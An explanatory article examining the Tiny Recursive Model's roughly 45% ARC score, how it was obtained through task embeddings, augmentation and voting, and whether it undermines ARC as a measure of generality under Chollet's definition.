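# Does the Tiny Recursive Model's ARC score show that ARC fails to measure generality?

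## What are ARC and the Tiny Recursive Model?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a family of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence. AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it has already learned. Many people read a high ARC score as a step towards general intelligence.

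The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a neural network that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung SAIL Montreal, presented in *Less is More* (2025). It has about 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while even small language models have billions. For ARC, it was trained only on ARC-style puzzles. It scored about 45% on the first version of ARC, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that it had beaten much larger language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

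Some critics argued that if a puzzle-only network of that size can beat general-purpose language models, then ARC does not measure generality. Generality here means the ability to learn a wide range of tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. Others replied that the score came from training on the test's own tasks.

### An ARC task

One ARC puzzle, or task, consists of a few demonstration pairs and usually one test input. A demonstration pair is an input grid together with its correct output grid. The files store colours as digits from 0 to 9, so a very easy invented task might look like this, with 0 for black:

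```
Demonstration 1    0 2 0        2 2 2
                   0 0 0   ->   0 0 0
                   0 0 0        0 0 0

Demonstration 2    0 0 0        0 0 0
                   0 0 0   ->   0 0 0
                   1 0 0        1 1 1

Demonstration 3    0 0 0        0 0 0
                   0 0 3   ->   3 3 3
                   0 0 0        0 0 0

Test input         0 0 0 0
                   0 0 0 4   ->   ?
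                   0 0 0 0
                   5 0 0 0
```

The rule is that each coloured cell fills its row with its colour. The first two demonstrations would also fit a rule in which the colour fills the nearest top or bottom edge, but the third rules that out. The test input is larger than any of the demonstrations and has two coloured cells instead of one, so copying an earlier output will not work. In the correct answer, the second row is all 4s, the fourth row is all 5s, and every other cell is black.

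The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and gets no credit unless every cell is correct. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* allowed three attempts at each test input; the current rules allow two. Most real tasks are much harder than this one, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and a median of three demonstration pairs, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

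The rules rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, contact and simple geometry, so a solver needs no language or facts about the world. Each task follows its own logic, which is meant to make it impossible to prepare for any particular task. People find the original version easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks.

### Public and hidden tasks

Anyone can download most ARC tasks with their answers. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the rest unpublished. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded this nonprofit in 2024 to maintain the benchmark and run a yearly competition. The numbers for the first version of ARC come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-1*, and those for the harder second version, released in March 2025, come from its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*.

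| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks | Developing and training systems |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Researchers score their own systems |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize scores outside companies' models |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Competition only |

The semi-private set is called that because ARC Prize has to send its tasks to companies' servers to test their commercial models, unlike the private set, which it uses only in the competition. The companies agree not to keep the semi-private tasks, but some leakage is possible.

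A system can score differently on different sets of ARC tasks. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, so when ARC Prize checks a researcher's result, it counts the public and semi-private scores as in good agreement under its testing policy if they are within 10 percentage points of each other. For ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, the margin is 3 points.

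### How TRM works

A large language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that a single wrong piece can make the whole answer wrong. TRM produces a complete grid, then revises it many times using the same small set of weights (parameters).

The computation uses three arrays of numbers. The first, x, represents the question. To build it, the program lays out the cells of one input grid in a sequence, turns each cell into a vector of 512 numbers, and adds a task embedding, a learned vector that identifies the task and its variant. The second array, y, is the current answer in the same embedded form. The third, z, holds intermediate results that do not correspond to any grid. Both y and z begin at preset values.

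The network, f, is a stack of two layers of the Transformer type, the design that language models also use. One round of work consists of two operations:

- z ← f(x + y + z), repeated n times
- y ← f(y + z), once

The network first updates the scratchpad several times using the question and the current answer, then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. Both steps use the same weights and differ only in whether the input includes the question, x. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares the scratchpad, z, to a language model's written chain of thought, because without it the network would have no record of how it reached its current answer, y. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles on which she tested most of her design choices, the version with separate y and z solved 87.4% of the puzzles. Merging y and z into one array lowered that to 71.9%, and splitting z into several arrays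 lowered it to 77.6%.

TRM runs T such rounds before anything checks the answer. In training, only the last round is used to compute gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. Computing gradients takes a lot of memory because the computer works backwards through the network and needs every intermediate result. The earlier rounds skip this step and only give the last round a better y and z to start from.

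After the last round, an output layer converts y into a colour for each cell. Training compares this grid with the correct one and adjusts the weights, which completes one supervision step. Each example can have up to 16 steps. Every step after the first starts from the y and z that the previous one produced, though no gradients flow back between steps. This trains the model to improve an unfinished answer as well as to produce a first one.

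Many examples do not need all 16 steps, so TRM learns when to stop. A small additional output estimates the probability that the current grid is entirely correct, and once the estimate passes one half, training moves on to another example. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed this early stopping, accuracy on unseen puzzles fell considerably, probably because training spent too long on the same examples. Stopping early saves time only in training. She describes the model's predecessor as running all 16 steps at test time, and TRM's published pseudocode also places the stopping rule in the training loop.

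All this repetition gives a two-layer network the depth of a much larger one. Jolicoeur-Martineau sets n = 6 and T = 3. Each round then applies the network seven times, six for z and one for y, and the depth of one supervision step is

3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers.

Over 16 steps, that comes to 672 layers, although the model stores the weights of only two and passes through them 336 times. The total may be lower for ARC, because *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) lists four updates of z per round in TRM's ARC settings instead of six. That would make 30 layers per step and 480 in all.

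TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network modelled loosely on the brain's fast and slow rhythms (Wang, Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*). Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network, dropped the extra pass that its stopping signal needed, and removed a shortcut that computed gradients for only the last two applications of the networks. The shortcut relies on y and z having settled to stable values, and she found that in HRM they probably had not. Of these changes, removing the shortcut made the most difference on Sudoku-Extreme, where TRM solved 87.4% of the puzzles without it and 56.5% with it.

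### The scores

Training TRM on ARC took around three days on four H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. The training data included the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, but not their test answers. TRM's final answers came from a vote over up to a thousand variants of each task. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared TRM's results with those of other systems, all with two attempts per test input. "Direct prediction" in the table is an ordinary Transformer of HRM's size that Wang and colleagues trained with HRM's procedure.

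| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 | Public evaluation |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 | Public evaluation |
| Direct prediction | 27 million | 21.0 | 0.0 | Public evaluation |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 | Semi-private |
| o3-mini-high | Undisclosed | 34.5 | 3.0 | Semi-private |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0 | 4.9 | Semi-private |
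| Grok-4-thinking | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 | Semi-private |

These figures are from 2025, and the language models are long out of date. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 by September 2026. Even in 2025, Grok 4 scored more than 20 points higher than TRM on ARC-AGI-1, and a purpose-built system on top of Grok 4 reached 79.6% on that benchmark and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

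As the last column of the table shows, TRM and the language models it beat were tested on different sets of tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau states that her results are for the public evaluation set. The language models' scores come from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, where the foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set. Other publications confirm this for three of the models. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two figures for o3-mini-high as semi-private scores, and ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* does so for DeepSeek R1. Future Timeline (2025) gives a semi-private score of 15.9% for Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2.

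So the comparison sets TRM's score on easier tasks against the language models' scores on harder ones. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM led o3-mini-high by 10.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.6, and ARC Prize allows a single system's scores on the easier and harder sets to differ by about that much. The original table therefore probably overstates TRM's lead. But TRM still scored above both models when ARC Prize later trained it again from the published code, with 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

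The scores in the ARC-AGI-2 column are even weaker evidence. Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat scores below 5% on that version as meaningful, because a few lucky partial patterns can produce them. By that standard, o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both scored below 5%, do not give TRM a meaningful baseline to beat. TRM's 7.8% is about nine tasks out of 120.

The comparison is much fairer within the top three rows, because those systems attempted the same public tasks after very similar training. TRM scored 4.3 points higher than HRM with about a quarter of the parameters, and its score was more than twice the ordinary Transformer's.

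### What Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded

Jolicoeur-Martineau's conclusions were about the size and design of networks. Her paper's title refers to a finding on Sudoku-Extreme. When she doubled TRM from two layers to four and halved the scratchpad updates to keep computation about the same, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. This surprised her, since larger networks usually do better. She suspects overfitting, in which a network with spare capacity fits the peculiarities of a small training set and then does badly on new examples. A tiny network that runs many times would get the depth without the spare capacity. She says she has no theory to back this explanation.

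She also writes that different problems may need different architectures and numbers of parameters. A variant of TRM without self-attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates each cell to all the others, was her best system on Sudoku, but it scored only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of her test mazes. TRM also gives one fixed answer to each question, which makes it unsuited to the many settings where several answers would be acceptable.

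The organisers of ARC viewed the paper similarly. They gave it the $50,000 first prize among 90 papers in their 2025 competition, and Chollet and colleagues presented it as evidence that very small networks can compete on ARC if they refine their answers repeatedly.

Jolicoeur-Martineau treats ARC as a hard benchmark on which machines had not yet reached human accuracy, and she never argues that TRM's score discredits it. She trained a separate network for Sudoku, for mazes and for ARC. When she writes that TRM "generalizes" better than HRM, she means that it gets more test items right after training on the same kind of puzzle. That is a much narrower property than the generality that ARC's critics and defenders later argued about.

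## Where did the 45% come from?

The replies to ARC's critics depend on the fact that TRM trained on the demonstration pairs of its test tasks. Several teams have since measured how much of the score came from this training and how much came from other parts of the procedure.

### The training data

For ARC-AGI-1, Jolicoeur-Martineau used 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, the 400 public evaluation tasks (demonstration pairs only) and 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a similar collection organised by concept.

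A neural network can learn very little from a few pairs per task, so the program makes about 1,000 variants of each task, a step called augmentation. It rotates or reflects all of a task's grids in the same way, swaps colours other than black, and shifts the grids' position. A variant can have a different rule from the original. In the example task above, each coloured cell fills its row, but if all the grids are rotated by 90 degrees, it fills its column.

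HRM used the same 960 tasks and the same kind of augmentation. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that HRM did almost as well with 300 variants per task as with 1,000, and came within 4% of the best score with 30.

### How a rule gets into the network

A language model usually receives a whole ARC task in one prompt. TRM receives one grid and one task embedding. For the example task, with slashes between rows, the difference looks like this:

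```
Language model:   020/000/000 -> 222/000/000
                  000/000/100 -> 000/000/111
                  000/003/000 -> 000/333/000
                  0000/0004/0000/5000 -> ?

TRM:              0000/0004/0000/5000 -> ?
                  + 512 learned numbers for this task and variant
```

TRM processes each demonstration as a separate training example, never together with the others. The program takes the first demonstration's input, adds the task's embedding, runs the network and compares the result with the correct output. It then uses the error to adjust the network's weights, which all tasks share, and the 512 numbers in that embedding. The second and third demonstrations use the same embedding, so numbers that suit only the first produce errors on the other two. Training therefore favours numbers that work for all three, and representing the task's rule may be the simplest way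 to achieve that.

At test time the weights and embeddings stay fixed. The program adds the trained embedding to the test input, where it serves the same purpose as the demonstrations in a language model's prompt. The network can therefore attempt only tasks that already have an embedding, and a new task needs more training first. ARC Prize calls this a major limitation of HRM. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the network the demonstrations as input. This worked well on larger collections of ARC-like puzzles, but embeddings did much better on ARC itself, which has few examples.

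Test-time training means adjusting a model's weights on the demonstration pairs of the tasks it is about to face. Most systems that use it train on other data first and then adapt to the test tasks, but HRM and TRM combine the two stages in one long run. Test-time training can also help an ordinary Transformer a great deal. The developer N8Programs reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a 50-million-parameter model solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks without it and 47.75% with it. The second figure also benefits from 128 augmented candidates and a second attempt, so test-time training accounts for only part of the difference.

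### Counting the parameters

The figure of 7 million parameters leaves out the embeddings. A rough estimate of their size is

960 tasks × 1,000 variants × 512 numbers ≈ 490 million.

The actual number is a little lower. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports 875,617 embeddings. They hold 448,315,904 numbers, while the network has 6,830,082 parameters. That makes about 912 variants per task instead of 1,000, probably because some tasks run out of distinct variants. For example, a task with only two colours besides black can be recoloured in 9 × 8 ways and turned or reflected in 8 ways, which gives 576 variants.

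The embedding table is about 66 times as large as the network. TRM uses only one row of it in each run, and more than half of the tasks in the table are not used in the test. Even with the whole table included, TRM has less than a thousandth of DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether TRM needs such a large table. In short training runs on the public training tasks, cutting each embedding from 512 numbers to 8 lowered accuracy from about 50% to 38%. But much of the table is redundant, because it stores every variant of a task separately, so they designed a replacement in which the variants share most of their description. A related 14-million-parameter network scored 62.7% on the evaluation tasks with this replacement, which has about 30 million numbers, and 60.0% with the full table. The table's raw size therefore overstates how much the network has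 to store about each task, while the usual figure of 7 million parameters excludes the table entirely.

### How much the other tasks contribute

In its main experiment on HRM, ARC Prize trained the model only on the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks, leaving out the 400 training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of its original 41%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". "Solutions" here means procedures for solving the tasks, since the training data did not contain the test outputs. The same analysis describes training HRM as writing a small program for each task into the network's weights.

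Even in this experiment, HRM trained on 400 tasks together, so learning one task could still help with another. A stricter version would train a new network for each task. ARC Prize did not have time for that, but predicted a score of about 21%, based on a system that worked this way.

That system is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu. According to ARC Prize's review of that year's competition (ARC Prize, 2025), it is a network of only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values on every task, trains on that task alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and then gives its answer. The training searches for the shortest description of the task, on the principle that a rule that compresses the examples well is likely to be right. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks without any other data or transfer between tasks.

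If ARC Prize's prediction is right, about 21 points of HRM's 41% don't depend on training on other tasks, another 10 come from training on the evaluation tasks together, and the last 10 come from the additional 560 tasks. But CompressARC and HRM have different designs and training objectives, so the 21-point figure is only a guess.

ARC Prize did not repeat the experiment on TRM. The division is probably similar for TRM, because it learns from the same tasks through the same kind of embeddings. It could still differ by several points, since TRM's network is smaller and its training computes gradients differently.

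These results also depend on how little data the other tasks supply. Zhao and colleagues added synthetic examples from Re-ARC, a set of handwritten programs that can generate 1,000 new pairs for each of the 400 public training tasks. They added none for the evaluation tasks, but the 14-million-parameter network's score on those tasks rose from 60.0% to 78.5%. The network must have learned something from the training tasks that helped with different ones. ARC Prize found little transfer when each training task had only a few pairs, and this experiment suggests that the shortage was a large part of the reason.

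### What happens without the right embedding

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) tested the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had trained from the published code. With the correct embedding for each task, the model solved 40% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, counting one answer per test input. It solved none when every task was given the same blank embedding, or when each was given a random embedding from another task.

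The embedding is TRM's only source of information about the rule, so this result doesn't prove that TRM had memorised the tasks. Without the embedding, the network receives a grid of coloured cells and no indication of what to do with them. A person who saw only the test input of the example task could not tell whether to fill rows, fill columns or do something else. A language model would have the same problem without the demonstrations in its prompt. A random embedding is worse than none, since it may supply the rule of another task.

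The 0% therefore shows where TRM keeps the rule, but not how general that rule is. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each embedding works as a key that retrieves a task-specific program, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they studied only the model's inputs and outputs. They also write that the evaluation tasks' identifiers do not overlap with those used in training, which conflicts with the accounts of both ARC Prize and Zhao and colleagues. If there were no overlap, their own result would be hard to explain, because an untrained embedding would carry no information about its task, yet the correct embeddings produced a score of 40%.

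A better test of memorisation is to freeze the shared network and test it on tasks that were not in its training data. Zhao and colleagues did this with networks of the same family trained on ARC-AGI-1. For each new task from ARC-AGI-2, they trained only new embeddings on the demonstrations. The frozen network solved 19.7% of 233 unseen training tasks and 4.5% of 114 public evaluation tasks with an embedding table like TRM's. It solved 39.7% and 10.8% with their redesigned embeddings, which needed just 512 new numbers per task.

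A network that had stored only a separate procedure for each old task could hardly do this, so the model's weights must contain operations that a new embedding can reuse. But those operations did not cover most of the new tasks, and almost 90% of the harder set remained unsolved even with the better embeddings.

### Voting and the second attempt

For TRM's final vote, the program makes rotated and recoloured variants of the test input, runs the network on each with that variant's embedding, reverses the changes, and counts identical output grids. When Roye-Azar and colleagues instead ran the network once on the original grid, accuracy fell from 40.00% to 29.25%.

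The second attempt adds a few points. Zhao and colleagues list TRM's published result as 40.0% with one attempt and 44.6% with two. Wang and Reid trained TRM again for *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) and got 40.75% and 43.88%. So roughly 29 of the 45 points come from a single run, 11 from voting, and 4 or 5 from the second attempt.

ARC Prize had found that voting made little difference for HRM. The two results are compatible because ARC Prize reduced the number of votes, while Roye-Azar and colleagues removed voting. A small vote probably provides most of the benefit. Wang and Reid report that the most popular grid received 41% of the votes on average, and based on their figures, the runner-up received about 9%. On a task with those shares, a single run would match the eventual winner only 41% of the time. If the runs were independent, a vote among 30 of them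 would match it almost every time, and hundreds more would change very little. ARC Prize also counted two attempts, which gives a small vote another chance to include the right grid.

Voting cannot help when the correct grid never appears, or when wrong grids get more votes. In Wang and Reid's run, TRM produced an average of 267 different grids per task, and the correct one was among them for 65.5% of tasks. So for more than 20% of tasks, TRM produced the correct grid but did not rank it in the top two.

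Voting may help partly because each variant has its own embedding, so if training captures the rule badly for some variants, the others can outvote them. The network can also get stuck while refining an answer. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) followed TRM's internal states on logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Nurikabe. Some runs reached the solution quickly. Others stayed near a wrong answer for several steps and then suddenly moved to the right one, or never left. Repeating a failed run gives the same result, so they added random noise, and eight of 100 noisy runs on one failed puzzle found the solution. They describe voting over variants as a common workaround for this problem.

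Ren and Liu had reached a similar view of HRM in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026). According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), they called it a "structured guesser" and improved its Sudoku accuracy by voting, but did not test whether the internal features they identified affected its answers. Every Sudoku follows the same rules, so this work helps explain how such networks search for an answer more than how they learn a new ARC rule from demonstrations.

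### The contribution of refinement

HRM's developers credited its score to the interaction between its slow and fast networks. ARC Prize replaced both with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, kept the rest of the procedure, and scored within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

This seems to conflict with the 21% that HRM's developers reported for an ordinary Transformer. The likely explanation is that ARC Prize's Transformer had the outer loop of supervision steps, each a new round of improvement. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of the experiments, HRM scored 19% when it trained without repeated rounds and 39% with them. A single extra round accounted for 13 of those 20 points.

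The loop matters mainly during training. ARC Prize trained one version of HRM with up to 16 rounds and then allowed it only one round at test time. It still scored more than 15 points higher than a version trained with one round. Training the model to correct unfinished answers apparently also improved its first answer.

Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar in TRM. Its accuracy was 38.25% after one recursion step and 40.5% after four, and six steps made no further difference. TRM's published code uses four, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025). The recursion steps appear to be the scratchpad updates within a round. The analysis does not mention reducing the 16 supervision steps around them, so even the "one-step" version may have revised its answer many times.

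The exact form of the recursion also seems to matter less than its presence. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged TRM's answer and scratchpad into a single array. Merging them directly, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried, led to severe overfitting. By the end of training, the network solved over 99% of its Sudoku training puzzles but at most 57.4% of new ones. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda then made parts of the array change slowly and read the answer only from those parts. This simpler model beat TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1 by 5.4 points. Some of that gain may come from other changes to the training procedure, since they used TRM's published ARC result instead of retraining it themselves.

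## Does the score refute ARC as a measure of generality?

TRM learned the rules of ARC tasks from their demonstrations, but only through long training on the same tasks it was later tested on. Whether that counts against ARC depends on what Chollet meant it to measure, and in 2019 he claimed less for it than its later reputation suggests.

### What Chollet claimed for ARC

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts to learn a task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high if the simplest program that handles the training examples needs large changes before it can handle the test. Leaving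 out some weighting terms, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

He expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. As an invented example, suppose two learners fully master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3, which gives 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs 0.8, which gives 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is twice as intelligent on the task.

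Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by priors and experience because developers can raise a system's skill by adding more of either. His example is a lookup table that responds to each new situation with the stored response to the most similar old one. It barely generalises, but with unlimited training data it could master any video game.

An ARC score is the share of tasks solved, with no such denominator. Chollet tried to control for priors and experience through the design of the test. The tasks rely only on ideas that small children have, each comes with a few demonstrations, and the evaluation tasks should be new to both the system and its developers. He also chose tasks for which he thought artificial data would be hard to generate. TRM's thousand variants per task got around that last safeguard, and the Re-ARC generators did so more thoroughly.

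Chollet also distinguishes the training procedure, which he calls the "intelligent system", from the trained network, which he calls a "skill program". He would compare the intelligence of two systems only if they can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start from similar priors. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience. He states that "comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison". A table that lists TRM's 45% beside a language model's 37% compares maximum realized skill.

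He also reserved the word "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new kinds of task across the whole range of human activity. He designed ARC to measure what he calls broad generalisation, the narrower ability to handle a wide category of related tasks, including ones that the system's creators did not foresee. He did suggest that a program with human-level ARC results could learn many other human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to an earlier hope that chess programs would lead to broad cognitive abilities. He acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else, and that ARC's tasks might overlap enough to allow unintelligent shortcuts.

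The later name, ARC-AGI, implies a stronger claim, since AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Chollet and colleagues explain that the change was meant to avoid confusion with other benchmarks. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, wrote that she was not a fan of the new name.

### The critics' argument

When programmers discussed the TRM paper on the forum Hacker News in October 2025, the user cubefox wrote that a model so small and narrow shows that ARC-AGI "doesn't actually test for AGI". Spelled out, the argument runs:

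1. A measure of generality should not rank a specialist above more general systems.
2. ARC ranked TRM above several large language models.
3. TRM is a specialist, and the language models are more general.
4. Therefore ARC does not measure generality.

On a strong reading, the claim that ARC fails to measure generality means that ARC scores carry no information about generality. On a weak reading, it means that they carry some, but raw scores cannot be used to rank different kinds of system by how general they are.

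The argument cannot establish the strong reading, because even a useful measure ranks some pairs in the wrong order. For example, running speed is evidence of general fitness, even though a sprinter who cannot swim will outrun most triathletes. The weak reading is much easier to defend, because TRM's high rank came from training on the test's own tasks rather than from chance, and other developers can train their models the same way.

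TRM outscored several language models, but it is less clear that they were "more general". They could do far more things than TRM, but Chollet's definition concerns the ability to learn new things, and a model could have many skills from its training and still be poor at acquiring others. If that was true of the language models of early 2025, they should have scored low on a good test. The problem for ARC is TRM's high score, if TRM really is a specialist.

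### Is TRM a specialist?

The trained network is certainly narrow. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, with different training settings, and no single design was best at everything. The version with self-attention solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudoku puzzles, while her best Sudoku version solved no mazes. According to The Decoder, TRM is unsuited to open-ended, text-based or multimodal work. The ARC network cannot attempt a new ARC task without more training.

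The Sudoku and maze results help the critics in another way. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high solved none of those puzzles, but few people would infer that a network that solves Sudoku is more general than a language model, since Sudoku was never a test of generality. The critics can reasonably ask why a much smaller lead on ARC should be stronger evidence of generality.

The learner that produced these networks is harder to classify. The same small design with self-attention learned three kinds of puzzle, each from a small dataset. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) reports that other researchers have since applied TRM to control problems and insurance pricing. By Chollet's definition, TRM's training procedure might even learn ARC-like tasks more efficiently than a language model's, because it starts with random weights and sees no text,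 but that efficiency would still cover only a narrow range of tasks.

Rauba and colleagues tested whether TRM's mechanism also helps a model that writes one character at a time, as language models do. They built seven models, from an ordinary Transformer to a version of TRM, and gave each the same amount of computation. The models had to copy, reverse or add short strings of characters. This table gives the share of characters that three of them got right:

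| Model | Addition (%) | Copying (%) | Reversing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer that reuses one layer | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| TRM adapted to write character by character | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The adapted TRM performed at about chance level. A simpler two-array model without TRM's inner loop of repeated scratchpad updates learned addition fairly well, so the inner loop probably made training fail.

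This is only modest evidence that TRM is a specialist. To make the test possible, Rauba and colleagues had to prevent each position from using information from later ones and stop the model from carrying its answer and scratchpad over between calls. The original TRM may rely on both of these abilities. The models were also tiny, and the results were sensitive to the training settings. Still, the experiment suggests that TRM's success on grids won't transfer easily to writing text.

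### A dilemma about the rules

The Hacker News user shawntan made a better argument, about what the organisers want ARC to test. It does not depend on which system is more general.

If ARC's designers want to know whether a system can generalise to the evaluation tasks, shawntan argues, they need better rules that don't allow systems to train on those tasks. If they instead want tasks that stay difficult even after a developer has seen the examples and generated many more, they should have checked how difficult the tasks were under heavy augmentation. The results of HRM and TRM suggest that the tasks were easier than ARC's name implies. Shawntan writes that ARC is not as "AGI complete" as it sets out to be, meaning that a system can do well on it without being generally intelligent.

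A complete ban on training would go too far, because every solver has to use the demonstrations, whether in training or in a prompt. The organisers could instead withhold the tasks from developers beforehand, which is the purpose of the hidden test sets. Shawntan also suspected that evaluation data had leaked into training. TRM did train on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, but not on their test answers.

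The other half of the dilemma is harder to answer. ARC was still difficult for TRM, which failed most of the tasks in both versions. But a few days of preparation were enough for TRM to reach its score, and Chollet and colleagues write that the benchmark's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for its tasks.

Another user, ACCount37, argued more mildly that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test spatial reasoning, a weak point of language models. In their view, this makes the tests useful, but not tests of AGI. This is close to the weak reading of the critics' conclusion.

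### Hackett's wider case

Callum Hackett (2026), in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, does not discuss TRM, but he argues that ARC fails by Chollet's own standard, which requires tasks to be new to the developer as well as to the system. Developers can guess what unpublished tasks will look like, and Hackett says these guesses should count as tasks they have already encountered. Developers who build on a language model also benefit from what the model has learned about puzzles and IQ tests.

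Hackett's main example is the ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 ARC competition. They trained a language model on large amounts of synthetic ARC data, trained it further on variants of each test task, and scored 53.5%. Hackett argues that this further training is not real adaptation because the system discards each task's adjusted model afterwards and never builds up a general understanding.

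He thinks no redesign can fully solve the problem. Developers need to know something about a test to build a system for it, but if they know enough to do that, they can guess its content, and the test will "permit unintelligent solutions". He connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people make it their target. An IQ test can indicate wider ability in people because they do not normally train for it, whereas ARC offers prizes to anyone who builds a system to beat it.

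TRM fits much of this description. Its developer did not need to guess, since the evaluation tasks were public. The augmentation also relies on her knowledge that a rotated or recoloured ARC task is still valid. Hackett's complaint about discarded models applies less well, because TRM keeps one network for all tasks, and the experiments with frozen networks showed that this kind of network can apply some of what it has learned to new tasks.

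The larger problem with his argument is that it would rule out every practical benchmark, since any test that engineers can work towards gives them some idea of its content. We therefore couldn't use his standard to distinguish good benchmarks from bad ones. Benchmarks differ in how much a developer can gain by guessing their content, and TRM's score is evidence that the gain from preparation was large on the public ARC tasks.

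### "The comparison was unequal"

The most common defence of ARC is that TRM trained on the tasks, while the language models had to solve them from a prompt. This difference explains the ranking, so the ranking does not discredit the test.

The explanation is probably right, but critics who hold the weak view can accept all of it. One of Chollet's aims for ARC was to control for experience, and the score does not do that if readers need to know how a system prepared before they can interpret it.

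Language models may also have been trained on ARC material. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that models were now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to digits by the colours that ARC assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but could not tell how much this raised its score. Gemini 3 is newer than the models that TRM beat, so this does not prove that those models had similar training data.

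### "Training on the demonstrations is fair"

Another defence is that TRM learned a rule from demonstration pairs, as every ARC solver must. Chollet's 2019 rules for ARC give the solver those pairs, and under his definition a system shows its intelligence during training.

Chollet and colleagues seem to agree. They group TRM with methods that train a new network for each task using only that task's examples, and they write that all the important task-specific training "occurs at test time". This is true of CompressARC but not of TRM, which trains one network on hundreds of tasks together. HRM's results suggest that including tasks from outside the evaluation set raises TRM's score.

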